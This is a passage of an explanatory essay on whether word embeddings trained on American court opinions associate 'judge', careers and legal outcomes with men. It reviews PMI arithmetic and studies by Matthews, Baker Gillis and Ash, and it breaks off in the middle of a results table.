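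Publication can widen the difference. Varsava (2024) found that in the federal appeals courts, opinions by men were more likely to be published than opinions by women, with other factors held constant. Publication makes an opinion binding precedent, which gives later judges more reason to cite it and sometimes to name its author. Opinions by women also received fewer citations overall, but this gap disappeared once Varsava accounted for publication. Individual judges' habits may matter too, since Ash and colleagues found that judges with a stronger gender slant cite fewer opinions by women.

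The premise about full names and titles is only partly right. American courts name judges in several ways, and many of them give an embedding little or no information about gender:

| Where the judge appears | Usual form | Sign of gender near the title |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a trial court's order | Full name and title | First name |
| List of judges at the head of an appeal | Often surnames and a shared title | Usually none |
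| US Supreme Court opinion | "Justice" and a surname | None since 1980; "Mr. Justice" before then |
| Unsigned ("per curiam") opinion | No named author | None |
| Citation of a separate opinion | Surname and "J." | None, and the title is only an initial |
| Discussion of a lower court's ruling | "The district court" or "the trial judge" | None, unless a pronoun follows |

*Bostock v. Clayton County* opens with "Justice Gorsuch" and gives no first name. The older form "Mr. Justice" is better evidence for the scarcity argument than first names are, because it put a male title directly beside a judicial one every time the Supreme Court referred to a justice by name. The court dropped the form a year before Sandra Day O'Connor became its first female justice.

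Matthews and colleagues observed that opinions usually give a person's full name once and then switch to the surname or a pronoun. Their example was Gerald Bostock, a party, but the same habit applies to judges. A surname can still acquire a gender association, because the embedding for "Ginsburg" will resemble the one for "she" if writers often use "she" and "her" near the name. But opinions about a lower court's ruling often avoid gendered pronouns by calling the judge "the court" and then "it".

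How the text is prepared also matters. Matthews and colleagues joined words into phrases if they scored at least 0.5 on normalized PMI, which ranges from -1 to 1. If "District Judge" passed that threshold, a signature such as "Mary Jones, District Judge" would have affected the vector for the joined phrase but not the vector for "judge". Software that strips headings and signatures from opinions would remove many of the full names.

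### Scarce compared with what?

Suppose that 12.3% is nevertheless the right share for mentions. PMI makes it possible to work out what follows. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measured gender bias by subtracting a word's PMI with male words from its PMI with female words. For "judge", with *F* standing for women's first names and *M* for men's, the overall frequency of "judge" cancels and leaves

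$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{judge},F)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{judge},M)=\ln\frac{P(\text{judge}\mid F)}{P(\text{judge}\mid M)}$$

The fraction compares how likely "judge" is to appear near a woman's name with how likely it is to appear near a man's. In Wikipedia, for example, Valentini and colleagues found a gap of 1.32 for "nurse", which means the word was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. Their measure is a reasonable stand-in for an embedding. Across occupations, it correlated at 0.69 with women's share of the workforce, compared with 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe.

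An invented corpus mentions people by first name 100,000 times, and 30,000 of those mentions are of women. The word "judge" is nearby in 1,000 cases, 123 with a woman's name and 877 with a man's. "Judge" therefore appears near 0.41% of the women's names (123/30,000) and 1.25% of the men's (877/70,000). The same gap follows from the proportions alone:

$$\ln\frac{123/877}{300/700}\approx -1.12$$

"Judge" is about a third as likely near a woman's name as near a man's, which is a strong male association. (The logarithms here are natural ones. In the base-2 units of the earlier nurse and engineer example, the gap would be -1.61.)

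The result changes completely if women are rarer in the rest of the text. In the table, women are 123 of the 1,000 named judges throughout, and only their share of all named people changes.

| Women among all named people | PMI gap for "judge" | "Judge" near a woman's name, relative to a man's |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | -1.12 | 0.33 times as likely |
| 23% | -0.76 | 0.47 times as likely |
| 12.3% | 0 | equally likely |
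| 5% | +0.98 | 2.7 times as likely |

When women are 12.3% of judges and 12.3% of everyone else, the word "judge" carries no information about gender, even though about seven of every eight named judges are men. With the same share of female judges, "judge" is associated with women if they are only 5% of the people in the corpus. If women were 33% of named judges and 30% of all named people, the gap would be +0.14, a slight female association for an occupation that is still two-thirds male.

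A shortage of women judges is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to associate "judge" with men. The missing figure is women's share of all the people named in opinions, including parties, witnesses, lawyers and police officers. That share may well have been very low in nineteenth-century case law, with its male merchants, landowners and attorneys, and is probably much higher in family law. In Wikipedia, "she" makes up about 23% of all uses of "he" and "she" (second row of the table), but pronouns in an encyclopedia are only a rough guide to names in court opinions.

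Counts also come with a margin of error that an embedding doesn't supply. Valentini and colleagues approximated the standard error of the gap by

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{123}+\frac{1}{877}}\approx 0.096$$

for the figures above, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about -1.31 to -0.93. The real uncertainty would be greater, because the formula treats each mention as independent and a corpus may name the same judge hundreds of times.

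Equal counts do not guarantee a neutral vector either, because training can change or even reverse an association. In the Wikipedia experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues, "architect" leaned slightly female in the corpus (-0.063) but male in the embedding (0.162).

The premise about ordinary text gives the argument some indirect support. In the books that Garg and colleagues studied, occupations in which about 12% of workers were women had clearly male scores. But that relation holds for text that mentions all sorts of people and occupations, and court opinions mention a narrower range.

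### Other routes to a male "judge"

Even if the vector for "judge" were clearly male, the cause would still be unknown. One obvious possible cause is the generic "he". The federal statute on recusal, which courts often quote when a party asks a judge to step aside, provides that a judge "shall disqualify himself" if his impartiality is reasonably in question. "Himself" appears within ten words of "judge" in the statute, which is inside the window that Matthews and colleagues used. Every quotation of the statute therefore adds to the male association, including quotations by women about women, and would do so even if half of all judges were women.

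*Subtly Sexist Language* called it surprising that lawyers and judges discussed male generics so little, given that neutral alternatives are readily available. Some writers have used female generics instead. According to Bustle, a study of Supreme Court opinions found that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg used them for judges and litigants. The generic "he" is also common for defendants, employers and owners, so it makes "judge" distinctively male only if it appears more often near "judge" than near other words.

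Courtroom vocabulary is another source of the association between judges and men. Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, sorted sentences from 6.7 million state court decisions by whether their pronouns and first names were male or female, and looked for words unusually common in each group. "Witness", "defendant" and "trial" were among the twenty words most associated with men, along with "office" and "company". The female list included "husband", "children" and "divorce", and no legal terms leaned female.

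"Judge" often appears near "trial", "defendant" and "witness". If "he" also appears near these words, the two vectors will become more similar because they share neighbours, as those of "midwife" and "she" did in the first section. This could happen even in a corpus that never named a judge. The male association would then come largely from the people who appear before the court, so appointing more women as judges would do little to weaken it.

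The names of male lawyers and parties have two opposing effects. They raise men's share of all named people, which makes "judge" less distinctively male by the PMI calculation. They also give legal vocabulary a male association that can spread to "judge" through shared neighbours. The calculation counts only names that appear near "judge", so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

Finally, the association may come from the measurement. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia and on five copies of it with the words shuffled. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its contexts, so no real gender association can survive. In the shuffled copies, frequent words still leaned male with both methods, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than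 about 10,000 times. The PMI measure had only a slight male skew, about the same at every frequency.

Valentini and colleagues attributed the distortion to male words being more frequent than female words. In their Wikipedia corpus, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. They tested only Wikipedia, with standard settings, but expected the problem wherever the two sets of gender words differ in frequency. "Judge" is one of the most common nouns in court opinions, so a male score for it needs a control. A researcher could compare it with similarly frequent words that have no obvious gender, such as "motion" or "appeal". If those words score as male to the same degree, the score for "judge" is little evidence that the model associates judges with men.

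### A direct test

The easiest first step would be to count the men and women named in court opinions. Matthews and colleagues used a database of state and federal judges that recorded gender to compile lists of first names. Researchers could match those records to the judges named in each opinion, estimate everyone else's gender from first names and pronouns, and calculate the PMI gap for "judge". This would replace both the 12.3% and the invented 30% with measured figures. It would show whether the names associate "judge" with men, but not how much of an embedding's association they account for.

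Testing whether the training text causes a bias requires changing the text and training again. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) developed a way to estimate how much each document contributes to a WEAT result, then checked the estimates by removing documents and retraining. In word2vec embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles, the WEAT comparison of science and arts with male and female words had an effect size of 1.35. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most, less than 1% of the corpus, reduced it to 0.11. Across their experiments, removing documents at random made a significant difference in only 2 of 36 cases.

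Removing opinions by men would be a poor test of the scarcity argument, because it would also remove the parties, lawyers and subjects in those opinions. Editing the names is cleaner. Researchers could train embeddings on the original corpus and on several altered copies:

| Change to the opinions | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Give enough male judges female names and pronouns to match women's share of other named people | Scarcity of women judges |
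| Make the same number of changes to lawyers and parties instead | Men elsewhere in the courtroom |
| Replace generic "he" and "himself" with neutral wording | Generic male language |
| Shuffle all the words | Word frequency |

The outcome is the gender association of "judge", "judges" and "justice", measured with several gendered word pairs and compared with that of equally frequent legal words. Scarcity would be a good explanation if changing the judges' names weakened the association substantially, and by more than changing the lawyers' and parties' names did. If the association hardly changed, the 12.3% figure would still be true but would explain little of it.

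Brunet and colleagues found that embeddings trained on the same text differ from one run to the next, so each version of the corpus needs several runs. They also found that rare words are much more sensitive to small changes in the text than common ones. The vector for "judge" should be fairly stable, but those for uncommon female first names may not be. In a test that relied on such names, their instability could look like a change in the association with judges.

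## What do embeddings trained on American court opinions show?

Several studies have looked for links between gender and work in embeddings of American case law, and two that each cover millions of opinions appear to disagree. Matthews and colleagues found that men were still more strongly associated with career words, and women with family words, in opinions from 2000 to 2020. Baker Gillis found that the link between men and employment words had faded to about zero after 1980. Most of the disagreement probably arises because the two scores measure different things. Neither study edited the text and retrained the embeddings, so neither shows what causes the links.

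### Twelve million opinions

Matthews and colleagues worked at Thomson Reuters Labs, part of the company that owns the legal research service Westlaw. Their corpus goes back to 1650 and includes federal, state and territorial courts, but not tribal courts. Rice, Rhodes and Nteta had already found racial bias in embeddings of American court opinions in 2019, using about a tenth as many documents.

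The program that joined common phrases before training went through the text twice, and the second pass allowed longer units, such as "hiring-and-firing" and "President-and-CEO". The researchers then trained skip-gram with the settings given in the first section and two others that matter for gender words. Words that occurred fewer than 30 times got no vector, which removes the rarest first names. The program also skipped many occurrences of very common words at random. In word2vec, a word that makes up a fraction *f* of the text keeps roughly

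$$\sqrt{t/f}$$

of its occurrences, and here *t* was 0.0001. Suppose "he" were 0.5% of all words and "she" 0.1% (invented figures). The program would keep about 14% of the uses of "he" and 32% of the uses of "she", so an imbalance of five to one would shrink to a little over two to one. This may reduce the distortion that comes from male words being more common, but it cannot remove it.

### Word lists for legal text

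The original career-family test used first names, which miss most references to a person in court opinions because judges soon switch to surnames and pronouns. Matthews and colleagues therefore ran their tests with three sets of gender words: the original names, a list of pronouns and common nouns, and a list of judges' first names.

The pronoun and noun list has ten words on each side, including "he", "himself", "man" and "boys" for men and their counterparts for women. The researchers took the judges' names from a biographical database from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records. They kept names that belonged to one gender at least 90% of the time, then dropped the 20% of names whose vectors were least like the average name, since many of those are also places or companies. They counted only capitalised forms, which helps separate names such as "Sue" from ordinary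 words. The final lists have 76 names each.

Despite its label, this list does not isolate judges, because the vector for "Mary" draws on every Mary in the corpus, most of whom were presumably parties, witnesses or relatives. The men's and women's lists also differ by generation. The men's names include "Horace", "Clarence" and "Earl", while the women's include "Kimberly", "Michelle" and "Stephanie".

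The other new lists contain words that might be associated with the names. General sentiment word lists work poorly on court opinions because judges express approval and disapproval in their own vocabulary. The researchers therefore took ten positive seed words, such as "agree" and "wise", and ten negative ones, such as "erroneous" and "untenable", from earlier work by Rice and Zorn. They added up the vectors in each group, subtracted one total from the other, and collected the words whose vectors pointed closest to the resulting direction. They then removed "manly", "gentlemanly" and "Bachelor" by hand because these words are obviously linked to gender.

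Most of the positive words in the resulting lists describe a person's character ("cheerful", "obedient", "nurturing", "thrifty"), whereas most of the negative words describe a bad argument or ruling ("meritless", "misapplied", "inadmissible"). A group could score as positive simply because judges discuss its members as people and rarely discuss their legal arguments. The positive list also includes "honorable", which is a title for judges in American courts.

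The researchers wrote the list of legal outcome words by hand. It uses "grant", "accept", "affirm", "approve" and "sustain" for success, and "deny", "decline", "vacate" and "overrule" for failure, with each verb in four grammatical forms. They expanded the original career and family lists to about a hundred words each, using the same search they had used for sentiment.

### The career-family result

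With the original word lists, the career-family association is nearly as strong in court opinions as on the web:

| Test | *d*, GloVe on web pages | *d*, word2vec on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.88 |
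| Male and female names, career and family | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The first two rows are controls, which check that the method picks up associations nobody disputes. The result for flowers and insects is predictably weaker because judges have little reason to write about either. An effect size of 1.75 is close to the maximum, so the scores of the male and female names hardly overlap.

Matthews and colleagues describe this result as a replication of the occupational bias found in earlier studies, which overstates it because the career list contains only one job. The expanded list has several more, including "engineer", "manager" and "comptroller", but about half of the expanded family words are male or female by definition. Roughly 30 are female, such as "grandmother" and "stepdaughter", and 20 are male. "Girls" is on both the family list and the list of female words, so one comparison is between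 a word and itself. The career list still includes "chairman". Because the expanded family list has more female words than male ones, its association with women is partly built in, and the original eight words are the cleaner test.

### Motions and sentiment

The tests of sentiment and outcomes produced much smaller effects. In the table below, a positive number means the male words are closer to "pleasant", "positive" or "grant" than the female words are.

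| Gender words | Pleasant and unpleasant | Positive and negative legal words | Grant and deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and nouns | -0.197 | 0.089 | 0.457 |
| Judges' first names | -0.495 | -0.254 | 0.603 |
| Original first names | 0.208 | -0.198 | 0.506 |

The two sentiment columns change sign depending on which words represent gender. Women score higher than men on ordinary pleasantness with judges' names but lower with the original names, although both lists consist of common American first names. The results therefore provide no consistent evidence of whether opinions are more positive about men or women.

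The grant-deny column is more consistent, with men closer than women to the words for success with all three lists. The effects are about medium by the usual convention. Matthews and colleagues reasonably concluded that a positive sentiment need not go with a positive outcome. They found the same divergence for race, where Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were closer than European ones to pleasant words but further from positive legal words.

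The grant-deny effect's meaning for litigants is less clear. The test counts "affirmed" as a success word and "vacated" as a failure word, but a defendant loses when an appeals court affirms a conviction and wins when it vacates one. First names are also ambiguous. A trial judge's signature often comes just after the ruling, so "granted" may be near "John" because John decided the motion, not because he filed it. Likewise, the test cannot distinguish women whose motions were denied from women judges who denied motions.

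The effects are also less certain than they look. The reported standard errors range from 0.003 to 0.013 and come from repeatedly taking subsamples of the word lists. Yet swapping one list of first names for another moves the pleasantness result by 0.70. A rough alternative is the textbook standard error for a difference between two groups of *n* words:

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}}$$

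This gives about 0.45 for the ten pronouns and nouns, 0.50 for the eight original names and 0.16 for the 76 judges' names. By this standard, only the judges' names give a grant-deny effect that is clearly different from zero. The career-family effect of 1.75 is large enough to pass easily, even with eight names on each side. (Word lists are not random samples, so these figures are only a guide.)

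### Leaving out old cases

A corpus that starts in 1650 contains much text from times when women could not vote, practise law or, in many cases, own property after marriage. If that text were the source of the bias, a company could fix its embeddings by discarding it. Matthews and colleagues tested this by training seven more embeddings, each on text from a later start year through 2020. The start years were 1865, 1896, 1930, 1954, 1968, 1980 and 2000. Several mark turning points in civil rights, such as 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

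The career-family association appeared at every date cut-off and with every set of gender words. It was extremely strong for both lists of first names and moderately strong for pronouns and nouns. The association between gender and positive or negative legal words stayed near zero at every cut-off for pronouns and nouns, but changed sign between cut-offs for first names. The researchers warned that these changes are hard to interpret because the gender associated with a name can also change over time. They concluded that a date cut-off does not effectively reduce gender or racial bias.

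In *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions*, Jinturkar (2023) found a similar result for race using GloVe embeddings trained on more than 6 million American cases from 1860 to 2009. Traditionally Black names were closer to unpleasant words in nearly all periods and regions, and Jinturkar found no evidence that the bias was greater before 1950 than after.

The cut-off experiment shows that opinions from before 2000 cannot be the only source of the association, since an embedding trained without them still has it. They may still contribute indirectly, because modern judges quote them. The other six comparisons are less informative than they seem, because every version of the corpus includes the opinions from 2000 to 2020, and similar results are partly due to this shared text. An embedding trained only on opinions from 1930 to 1950 would be better evidence of change over time,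 but the researchers wanted to know what a modern legal tool would contain.

A more serious limit of the cut-off experiment is that *d* ignores the scale of the scores. Its value would be the same if the gap between male and female names and the variation among names had both halved since 1930. The experiment therefore shows that male and female names remain well separated, but not whether the gap between them has narrowed.

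### Seven areas of law

Women might be associated with family words simply because many women in the opinions appear in divorce and custody cases. Splitting the corpus by subject is a way to check this. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of each point of law in an opinion, and file them under a numbered classification. Matthews and colleagues used these numbers to sort opinions into contracts, crimes, government, persons (which includes family relations), property, remedies and torts, then trained an embedding for each category.

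With pronouns and nouns as the gender words, the career-family association was large in all seven areas of law, and the original and expanded lists gave similar results. So family law cannot account for all of the association, although the sorting may not separate the subjects completely, since an opinion about a divorce may well have headnotes on property too.

The other tests varied more across areas of law. The grant-deny effect was substantial everywhere except in criminal law. For positive and negative legal words, the effect was strong only in crimes and property. A developer who checked a legal embedding only on the whole corpus could therefore miss a bias in the area where the tool will be used. Replacing the original first names with judges' first names changed the size of several effects and sometimes their direction, but it made the grant-deny effect larger in every area.

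### No test of the word "judge"

None of these experiments tests "judge". It is not among the gender words, the sentiment words or the outcome words. It is also missing from the expanded career list in the paper's supplement, as are "lawyer" and "attorney".

The scarcity argument is therefore untested. The career-family result shows that court opinions can transmit a gender stereotype about work in general, which makes it somewhat more plausible that "judge" leans male. It does not show that "judge" does lean male or that the judges' names contribute to such a lean. Whether "judge" leans male would depend on how male the rest of the text is, as the third section explained.

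The seven cut-off embeddings could have provided a rough check on the scarcity argument if the researchers had looked up one more word, "judge". The share of women on the bench has risen sharply since the late 1970s, so if scarcity matters, "judge" should lean less male in the embedding that starts in 2000 than in the one that starts in 1865. A decline would not have proved the argument, because the use of generic "he" and the people who appear in court changed over the same years. But no decline would have been some evidence against it.

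### Word lists taken from the opinions

Baker Gillis objected that researchers choose word lists by intuition and rarely explain the choice, and that two lists meant to represent the same theme can give nearly opposite results. The alternative was to draw the words from the opinions themselves.

The text came from the Caselaw Access Project, a digitised collection from the Harvard Law School Library. The project's page *Historical Trends* puts the whole collection at about 12 billion words. Baker Gillis trained word2vec on 6.7 million state court decisions and scored each word list by its average cosine similarity to male words compared with female words. Unlike *d*, this score keeps its original scale. (The formula printed in the paper would make male-leaning words positive, but the reported results have the opposite sign. Below, as in the paper, a negative score means closer to men.)

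Baker Gillis called a result significant if it was more than one standard deviation from the average score of the 20,000 most frequent words in the embedding. That average was -0.0042, and the standard deviation was 0.0738.

The standard lists failed this test. The eight career words that Caliskan and colleagues used, combined with the gender words of Garg and colleagues, scored -0.03, only about a third of a standard deviation from the average. Using only part of the career list made the score positive, at 0.013. Garg's gender words also include "mother", "uncle" and "nieces", so they are a poor choice for comparing work with family.

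To build new lists, Baker Gillis divided sentences into male and female ones, as the third section described, and ranked every word by a weighted log-odds ratio. The political scientists Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn had developed this measure to compare the vocabularies of two groups. Let *m* and *f* be a word's counts in the male and female sentences, each with a small amount added according to how common the word is in the whole corpus, and let *M* and *F* be the totals for all words. The score is

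$$z=\frac{\log\dfrac{m}{M-m}-\log\dfrac{f}{F-f}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{m}+\dfrac{1}{f}}}$$

The numerator compares the word's odds in the two groups, and the denominator is the approximate standard error of that comparison. Dividing by the standard error keeps rare words from dominating the ranking. Suppose the male sentences contain 1,000,000 words and the female sentences 500,000 (these figures are also invented). "Salary", with adjusted counts of 610 and 110, is about 2.8 times as common in the male sentences and scores 9.8. "Stevedore", with adjusted counts of 3.1 and 0.1, is 15.5 times as common in the male sentences but scores only 0.9, because a difference based on so few occurrences could easily be due to chance.

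Baker Gillis kept the 250 most male and 250 most female words and grouped them by theme. The two largest groups were employment (words such as "office", "pay", "engineer" and "client") and family ("husband", "baby" and "widow"). Employment scored -0.19, about 2.5 standard deviations towards men, and family scored 0.22, about three standard deviations towards women. Every word in each group leaned the same way, whichever pair of gender words represented male and female.

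A second version replaced the manual grouping with k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector is in the group whose average is nearest. Of 300 clusters, 17 contained at least five of the 500 gendered words, and 16 of those passed the significance threshold. Some reflected themes the researcher had not looked for. One group of words associated with women included "unchaste", "lewd" and "seduced", and one associated with men included "shot", "drunk" and "fight".

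### Choosing gendered words and finding them gendered

The new lists performed better than the old ones largely because of how Baker Gillis chose them. The log-odds ranking picks words that share sentences with male or female pronouns and names, and an embedding of the same text gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. A word among the 250 most male in the corpus will therefore almost certainly lean male in its embedding, and a list of such words will lean male as a whole. The words and gender pairs agree for the same reason. This agreement shows that the selection worked, but not that employment in general is a male theme in case law.

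Testing the lists on opinions not used in the ranking would only partly solve the problem. It would catch words that made the list by chance, but words chosen for their association with men in one half of the corpus should show the same association in the other half. A fair test of employment needs words chosen without regard to gender, such as every occupation in the census.

The comparison between old and new lists is also flawed because Baker Gillis changed the gender words at the same time, keeping only those among the 500 most gendered words and leaving out family terms. The move from -0.03 to -0.19 therefore reflects both changes, and the paper does not separate their effects. Leaving out the family terms was sensible, but the original career words might also have scored higher with the new gender words.

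All the employment words came from the male side of the ranking and all the family words from the female side. The ranking selected words by gender, not by theme, so the circularity does not explain this division. The division is good evidence that judges wrote about men and women in different contexts. The same difference can be seen in the word counts without an embedding.

### The decline until 1980

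Baker Gillis then repeated the analysis for each five-year period over the past hundred years. Employment words were closer to men in every period before 1980. After that, the score stayed around zero, leaning slightly towards women. The association between women and family words declined steadily from 1920.

This decline closely tracked women's entry into the labour force. A regression of the employment score on the gap between women's and men's shares of the workforce had an R² of 0.88, and the same regression for family words had an R² of 0.87. The p-values were around one in a billion.

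The figures are less decisive than they sound, because they come from only about 20 periods and from series that mostly move in one direction. Any two such series will fit each other well. The US population also grew throughout the century and would probably predict the employment score about as closely, even though population growth is not a plausible cause of less sexist legal language. The p-values are also misleading, because the usual formula treats the periods as independent, when each one closely resembles the one before.

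A better test would check whether the employment score moved most when women's employment rose fastest, perhaps with a delay, as it should have if the workforce affects legal language. Garg and colleagues had stronger evidence for books because they compared many occupations within each decade, so a general trend over time could not produce the correlation. Baker Gillis presented the regression as consistent with a link between women's employment and legal language, which is the most it can support.

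The word counts also suggest that gendered language continued after 1980. Apart from pronouns, "husband" was the most female word in every period up to 2017. No family word appeared among the most male words until "wife" did in 2005.

### Why the two studies disagree after 1980

Both studies include opinions from after 2000, so the age of the text cannot explain why one found a strong association and the other found almost none. The methods differ in several other ways:

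| | Matthews and colleagues | Baker Gillis |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Federal, state and territorial | State |
| Work words | Career words from psychology, and an expanded list | Employment words that are gendered in the corpus |
| Family words | Subtracted from the career score | Scored separately |
| Gender words | First names, or pronouns and nouns | The most gendered terms, without family words |
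| Most recent text | 2000 to 2020 together | Five-year periods up to 2017 |
| Score | Standardised (*d*) | Average difference in cosine |

The most important difference is probably that family words are scored separately. Suppose that in recent opinions, male and female names both have a cosine of 0.20 with career words, while family words have a cosine of 0.22 with male names and 0.30 with female names. A score for work alone would be zero, as Baker Gillis found. The WEAT score would be 0.20 - 0.22 = -0.02 for the male names and 0.20 - 0.30 = -0.10 for the female names, a gap of 0.08. If the standard deviation of the names' scores were 0.045, *d* would be about 1.8. The embedding would then have no stronger link to work for men than for women, but a nearly maximal career-family effect due entirely to family words.

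Standardisation widens the difference further, because *d* can stay high while the underlying gap shrinks. Ash and colleagues trained 24 embeddings on the opinions of the federal appeals courts as a whole and calculated the cosine between the gender direction and a direction running from family words to career words. The values lie between 0 and 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. They are not directly comparable with a *d* of 1.75, because the method and word lists were different, but they suggest that the association in legal text may be consistent without being very large.

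The choice of gender words also matters. Matthews and colleagues found the strongest effects with first names, which Baker Gillis did not use for scoring. Their effect was only moderately strong with pronouns and nouns, which are closer to the words Baker Gillis used. The shorter periods could also have made Baker Gillis's later scores noisier, but noise alone would not explain why those scores settled near zero.

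Later research on American opinions has mostly addressed related subjects. *Centering and Decentering Women* (Konet and McCammon, 2024) examined how the Supreme Court wrote about women in cases on discrimination at work and in education, but one court's discrimination cases are too narrow a sample to establish a trend across millions of opinions. The simplest way to resolve the disagreement would be to use a single embedding of opinions from 2000 to 2020 and report the career and family scores separately, as plain differences in cosine similarity, for the same set of gender words. If the career score were near zero, both studies would be right about recent opinions, and "men are associated with careers" would misdescribe what Matthews and colleagues found in those opinions.

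## Do the associations record facts or reveal judges' attitudes?

Court opinions link women with family words even outside family law, but an embedding could look much the same whether the link comes from the facts of the cases or from judges' attitudes. If the women in the cases were mostly wives and mothers and the men mostly employees or business owners, accurate opinions would produce the association. Judges could also produce it by writing about men and women differently when the facts are alike, for example by mentioning that a woman suing her employer has three children but omitting the same detail about a man.

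Researchers often call both of these "bias". Baker Gillis defined gender bias as "a measurable asymmetry in language when discussing men versus women", which includes asymmetries that accurately reflect the facts of the cases. In Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, Caliskan said that AI absorbs biases from language because language represents "cultural facts and statistics about the world". Occupation vectors closely match employment figures, which fits that description, at least for ordinary text.

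Facts and attitudes are hard to separate in legal vocabulary. Baker Gillis wondered whether the absence of legal terms among the most female words means that the law fails to recognise women as independent legal entities in the way it does men. Criminal law offers a more mundane explanation, since "guilty" and "sentence" were among the most consistently male words and most people accused of crimes are presumably men. Baker Gillis noted that women are no less likely to be defendants in some areas, such as torts, but a count across all case law mixes those areas with criminal cases.

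### Accurate associations can still mislead

A legal tool can go wrong whether the associations record facts or reveal judges' attitudes. Suppose a program must decide whether "she" refers to the judge or to a witness, and it assumes that judges are men. About two-thirds of sitting federal judges are men, so the assumption is right more often than not. But it is wrong for every woman on the bench, which matters to a lawyer who needs to know what one particular judge said. Even associations that were once accurate can go out of date, because old court opinions stay in the corpus. If the association comes from judges' attitudes, the program's guesses may not even be right on average.

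Matthews and colleagues warned that stereotyped embeddings may cause harm in classification, information extraction and question answering. The warning applies wherever the stereotypes came from, but the source still matters because only the explanation based on judges' attitudes is a criticism of judges. The source also determines whether replacing old opinions with recent ones would help. It would if the associations record outdated facts, but not if they come from a way of writing that recent judges share.

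### A gender slant score for each judge

Ash and colleagues tried to isolate the judges' contribution by comparing judges with each other. They started with 380,000 published opinions of the federal appeals courts, known as circuit courts, from 1890 to 2013. For each judge, they collected the majority opinions that judge had written and trained a separate GloVe embedding on them. The gender slant of judge *j* is

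$$\mathrm{slant}_j=\cos\left(\overline{\text{male}}_j-\overline{\text{female}}_j,\;\overline{\text{career}}_j-\overline{\text{family}}_j\right)$$

where each bar is the average of the vectors for a list of words. The left-hand difference is the gender direction and the right-hand one runs from family to career. Slant is positive if the judge's writing links men with careers and women with families, and negative if it does the reverse.

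Each list has ten words. The researchers began with a standard dictionary of word categories, dropped words with special legal meanings, and kept the most frequent of the rest. The career list includes "company", "work", "employee" and "benefits", and the family list includes "wife", "husband", "mother" and "son". They avoided first names, which they considered too rare in legal writing.

One judge's opinions are a small corpus, so a few unusual cases could distort the vectors. To reduce this risk, the researchers built 25 versions of each judge's corpus by drawing sentences at random, with replacement, until each version had as many sentences as the original. They trained an embedding on every version and took the median slant. They also checked whether male first names fell closer than female ones to the male end of each judge's gender direction. Male names often did not for judges with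 little text, so the main analysis keeps only judges with at least 1.5 million words. That leaves 139 judges, 17 of them women, out of the roughly 1,000 who served in the period.

Slant was positive for almost all of them, with an average of 0.186 and a standard deviation of 0.132.

### Does slant measure attitudes?

Some of the variation between judges could easily come from their cases. Judges born in the 1930s had slant about 0.77 standard deviations lower than those born before 1920, but the older judges also served when fewer women had jobs. Ash and colleagues printed randomly chosen sentences that contain the listed words close together, and most of them state plain facts that any judge would have to include in some form. For example, "He had to stop work because of the back pain" links a man with work, and "mrs willging and her husband were wheat farmers" links a woman with family.

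Other results are harder to explain by the cases judges hear. Among the 98 judges with information about their children, those with a daughter had slant 0.49 standard deviations lower than those without one, after adjustment for the number of children and other characteristics. Whether a child is a girl is close to random and shouldn't affect which cases a judge hears. A more precise estimate would be excellent evidence that slant reflects attitudes, but this one is significant only at the 10% level. High-slant judges also used phrases such as "he or she" less often, which is a choice of wording and not a fact about a case.

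The researchers also asked a law student to read pairs of opinions, one by a high-slant judge and one by a low-slant judge, and pick the one with more empathy towards women. All the opinions came from gender-related cases decided in favour of women's rights. The student, who did not know the judges' scores, chose the low-slant judge in 13 of 20 pairs. Random guessing would do at least as well about 13% of the time, so this check adds little evidence.

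The passages that the student marked as empathic also show that one sentence can both record a fact and reveal a judge's attitude. One passage describes a sheriff's department's response to a complaint as "an institutional shrug of the shoulders", which is clearly the judge's view. Another reports that a plaintiff "feared for her safety", which is a fact, but a less sympathetic judge might have left it out.

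### What random assignment adds

The main evidence comes from judges' decisions. Panels of three judges hear federal appeals, and within each court and year the assignment of judges to cases is close to random. High-slant and low-slant judges in the same court and year should therefore receive similar cases on average, so a high-slant judge's votes should not look conservative merely because that judge heard weaker claims.

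Chilton and Levy had earlier found departures from randomness in four circuits, which they attributed to practical matters such as holiday schedules. Ash and colleagues found that most of their own results held when they excluded those circuits.

Random assignment does not make slant itself random. High-slant judges differ from low-slant ones in age and sex, and perhaps in politics. The researchers therefore estimated

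$$\mathrm{vote}_{ij}=\beta\,\mathrm{slant}_j+\gamma' X_j+\delta_{\text{court, year}}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The vote is 1 if judge *j* voted against expanding women's rights in case *i*, and 0 otherwise. *X* contains the judge's sex, race, religion, birth cohort, law school and similar characteristics, including the appointing president's party. δ restricts the comparison to votes in the same court and year, and β is the change in the probability of a vote against expanding women's rights for each one-standard-deviation increase in slant. Similar equations cover the other outcomes in the table. The last column repeats each estimate with slant calculated from opinions unrelated to gender.

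| Outcome | Average | Effect of one standard deviation more slant | Same, with gender-related opinions left out of the slant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote against expanding women's rights | 60.6% | +4.1 points | +4.6 points |
| Vote to reverse a woman district judge, relative to a man | 15.7% for women, 18.0% for men | +1.0 point | +0.9 points |
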